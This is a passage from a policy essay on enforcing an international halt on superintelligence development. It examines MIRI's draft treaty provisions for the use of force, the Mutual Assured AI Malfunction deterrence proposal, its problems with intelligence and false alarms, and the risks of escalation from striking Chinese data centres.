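If waiting and payment both failed to bring China in, a coalition could consider sabotage or attack. MIRI's draft allows members to act on "credible evidence" that any state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, though that article refers to states that have suffered an armed attack. Except in emergencies, members must try milder steps before using force, including an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. Members may not use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or change a government, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. MIRI states these terms in detail because it thinks clear threats deter better than vague ones.

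The companion draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which makes evidence easier to find. China's largest known sites can pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in half a day, so if China stayed out and its companies carried on as they do now, members could have grounds for an attack within the first week.

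MIRI cites several precedents: Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges; the 1998 bombing of Iraq; and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The lasting effect of these attacks is also doubtful. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000.

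### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that force could restrain the great powers without any treaty. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain permanent dominance through AI, and that since each side knows this, neither would make the attempt.

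The sabotage could escalate step by step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, secretly corrupting models and, at the extreme, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It considers such a standoff a possible default outcome, but one that would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. To keep the threats from causing a war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway and that such measures could turn those threats into stable deterrence.

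MAIM would not need China's signature, but it was designed for two states that are both racing. Under a halt, members would have no advanced projects for China to sabotage, so the threat of sabotage would deter only China, which would have to decide whether to believe it. China would also have no need to strike first to protect its place in the race, which would remove one source of instability.

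The commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that deterrence depends on intelligence that neither country is likely to have. Rivals can see chips and data centres but not a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Work spread across many laboratories is harder to follow, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spying also makes matters worse, since a state that can watch a rival's laboratory can steal from it.

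False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in fifty large projects is dangerous, and agencies correctly flag 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three in four attacks would hit harmless projects. A fixed FLOP ceiling avoids arguments about what counts as a violation, but only by treating many harmless projects as dangerous.

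**Hardened sites.** China could bury its data centres, guard its networks and keep copies of its models elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which it considers dangerously unstable. The formula for how long a holdout needs gives an idea of how much an attacker would have to destroy. To buy four and a half years, the middle of Johnson's estimate for the nuclear programme, it would have to reduce China's largest possible training run by these amounts:

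| Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of capacity to destroy |
|---|---|
| Sixfold | 99.97% |
| Threefold | 99.3% |
| 1.5-fold | 84% |

Even the last figure would be hard to achieve. Horinger and the VNET site at Ulanqab together hold only about a tenth of China's chips, so China could lose both and still assemble a large cluster from the rest. The estimate also assumes that growth after the attack would be no faster than before, but a government under attack would more likely give AI priority for every chip its factories made. Only strikes on the chip factories would slow the growth, and those would come much closer to open war.

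Missile strikes would carry a greater risk of escalation than cyberattacks. A cyberattack that corrupted a training run might not provoke retaliation, especially if China could not prove who was responsible. A strike on Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, and Beijing would have to judge within minutes whether more missiles were coming. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is among those who doubt the analogy between Cold War deterrence and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). One reason for doubt is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, while MAIM requires a state to attack first, on uncertain evidence. Members of a halt might still take that risk if they were convinced that the alternative was extinction, but they seem much less likely to take it over a training run that might only produce a better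 chatbot.

### One bomb and one superintelligence

All three treaties could tolerate failure. China's first bomb did not end the nuclear order, and a few more years of CFCs did not destroy the ozone layer. The case for a halt assumes that a single superintelligence might end everything, and if that is right, a treaty that holds nearly everywhere has still failed. The precedents are more encouraging if the first superintelligence is powerful but controllable. A later Chinese one might then resemble India's bomb, a serious setback that the treaty's members survived, and a halt that only reduced the number of builders would be worth having.

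The same premise makes one part of the problem easier. A nuclear bomb protects its owner, which is why Mao wanted one and why no treaty could have stopped him from seeking one. An uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If China's leaders came to believe this, they would have a reason to refrain whether or not they had signed a treaty. Sabotage or bombing, however, could convince them that they needed the technology to defend themselves.
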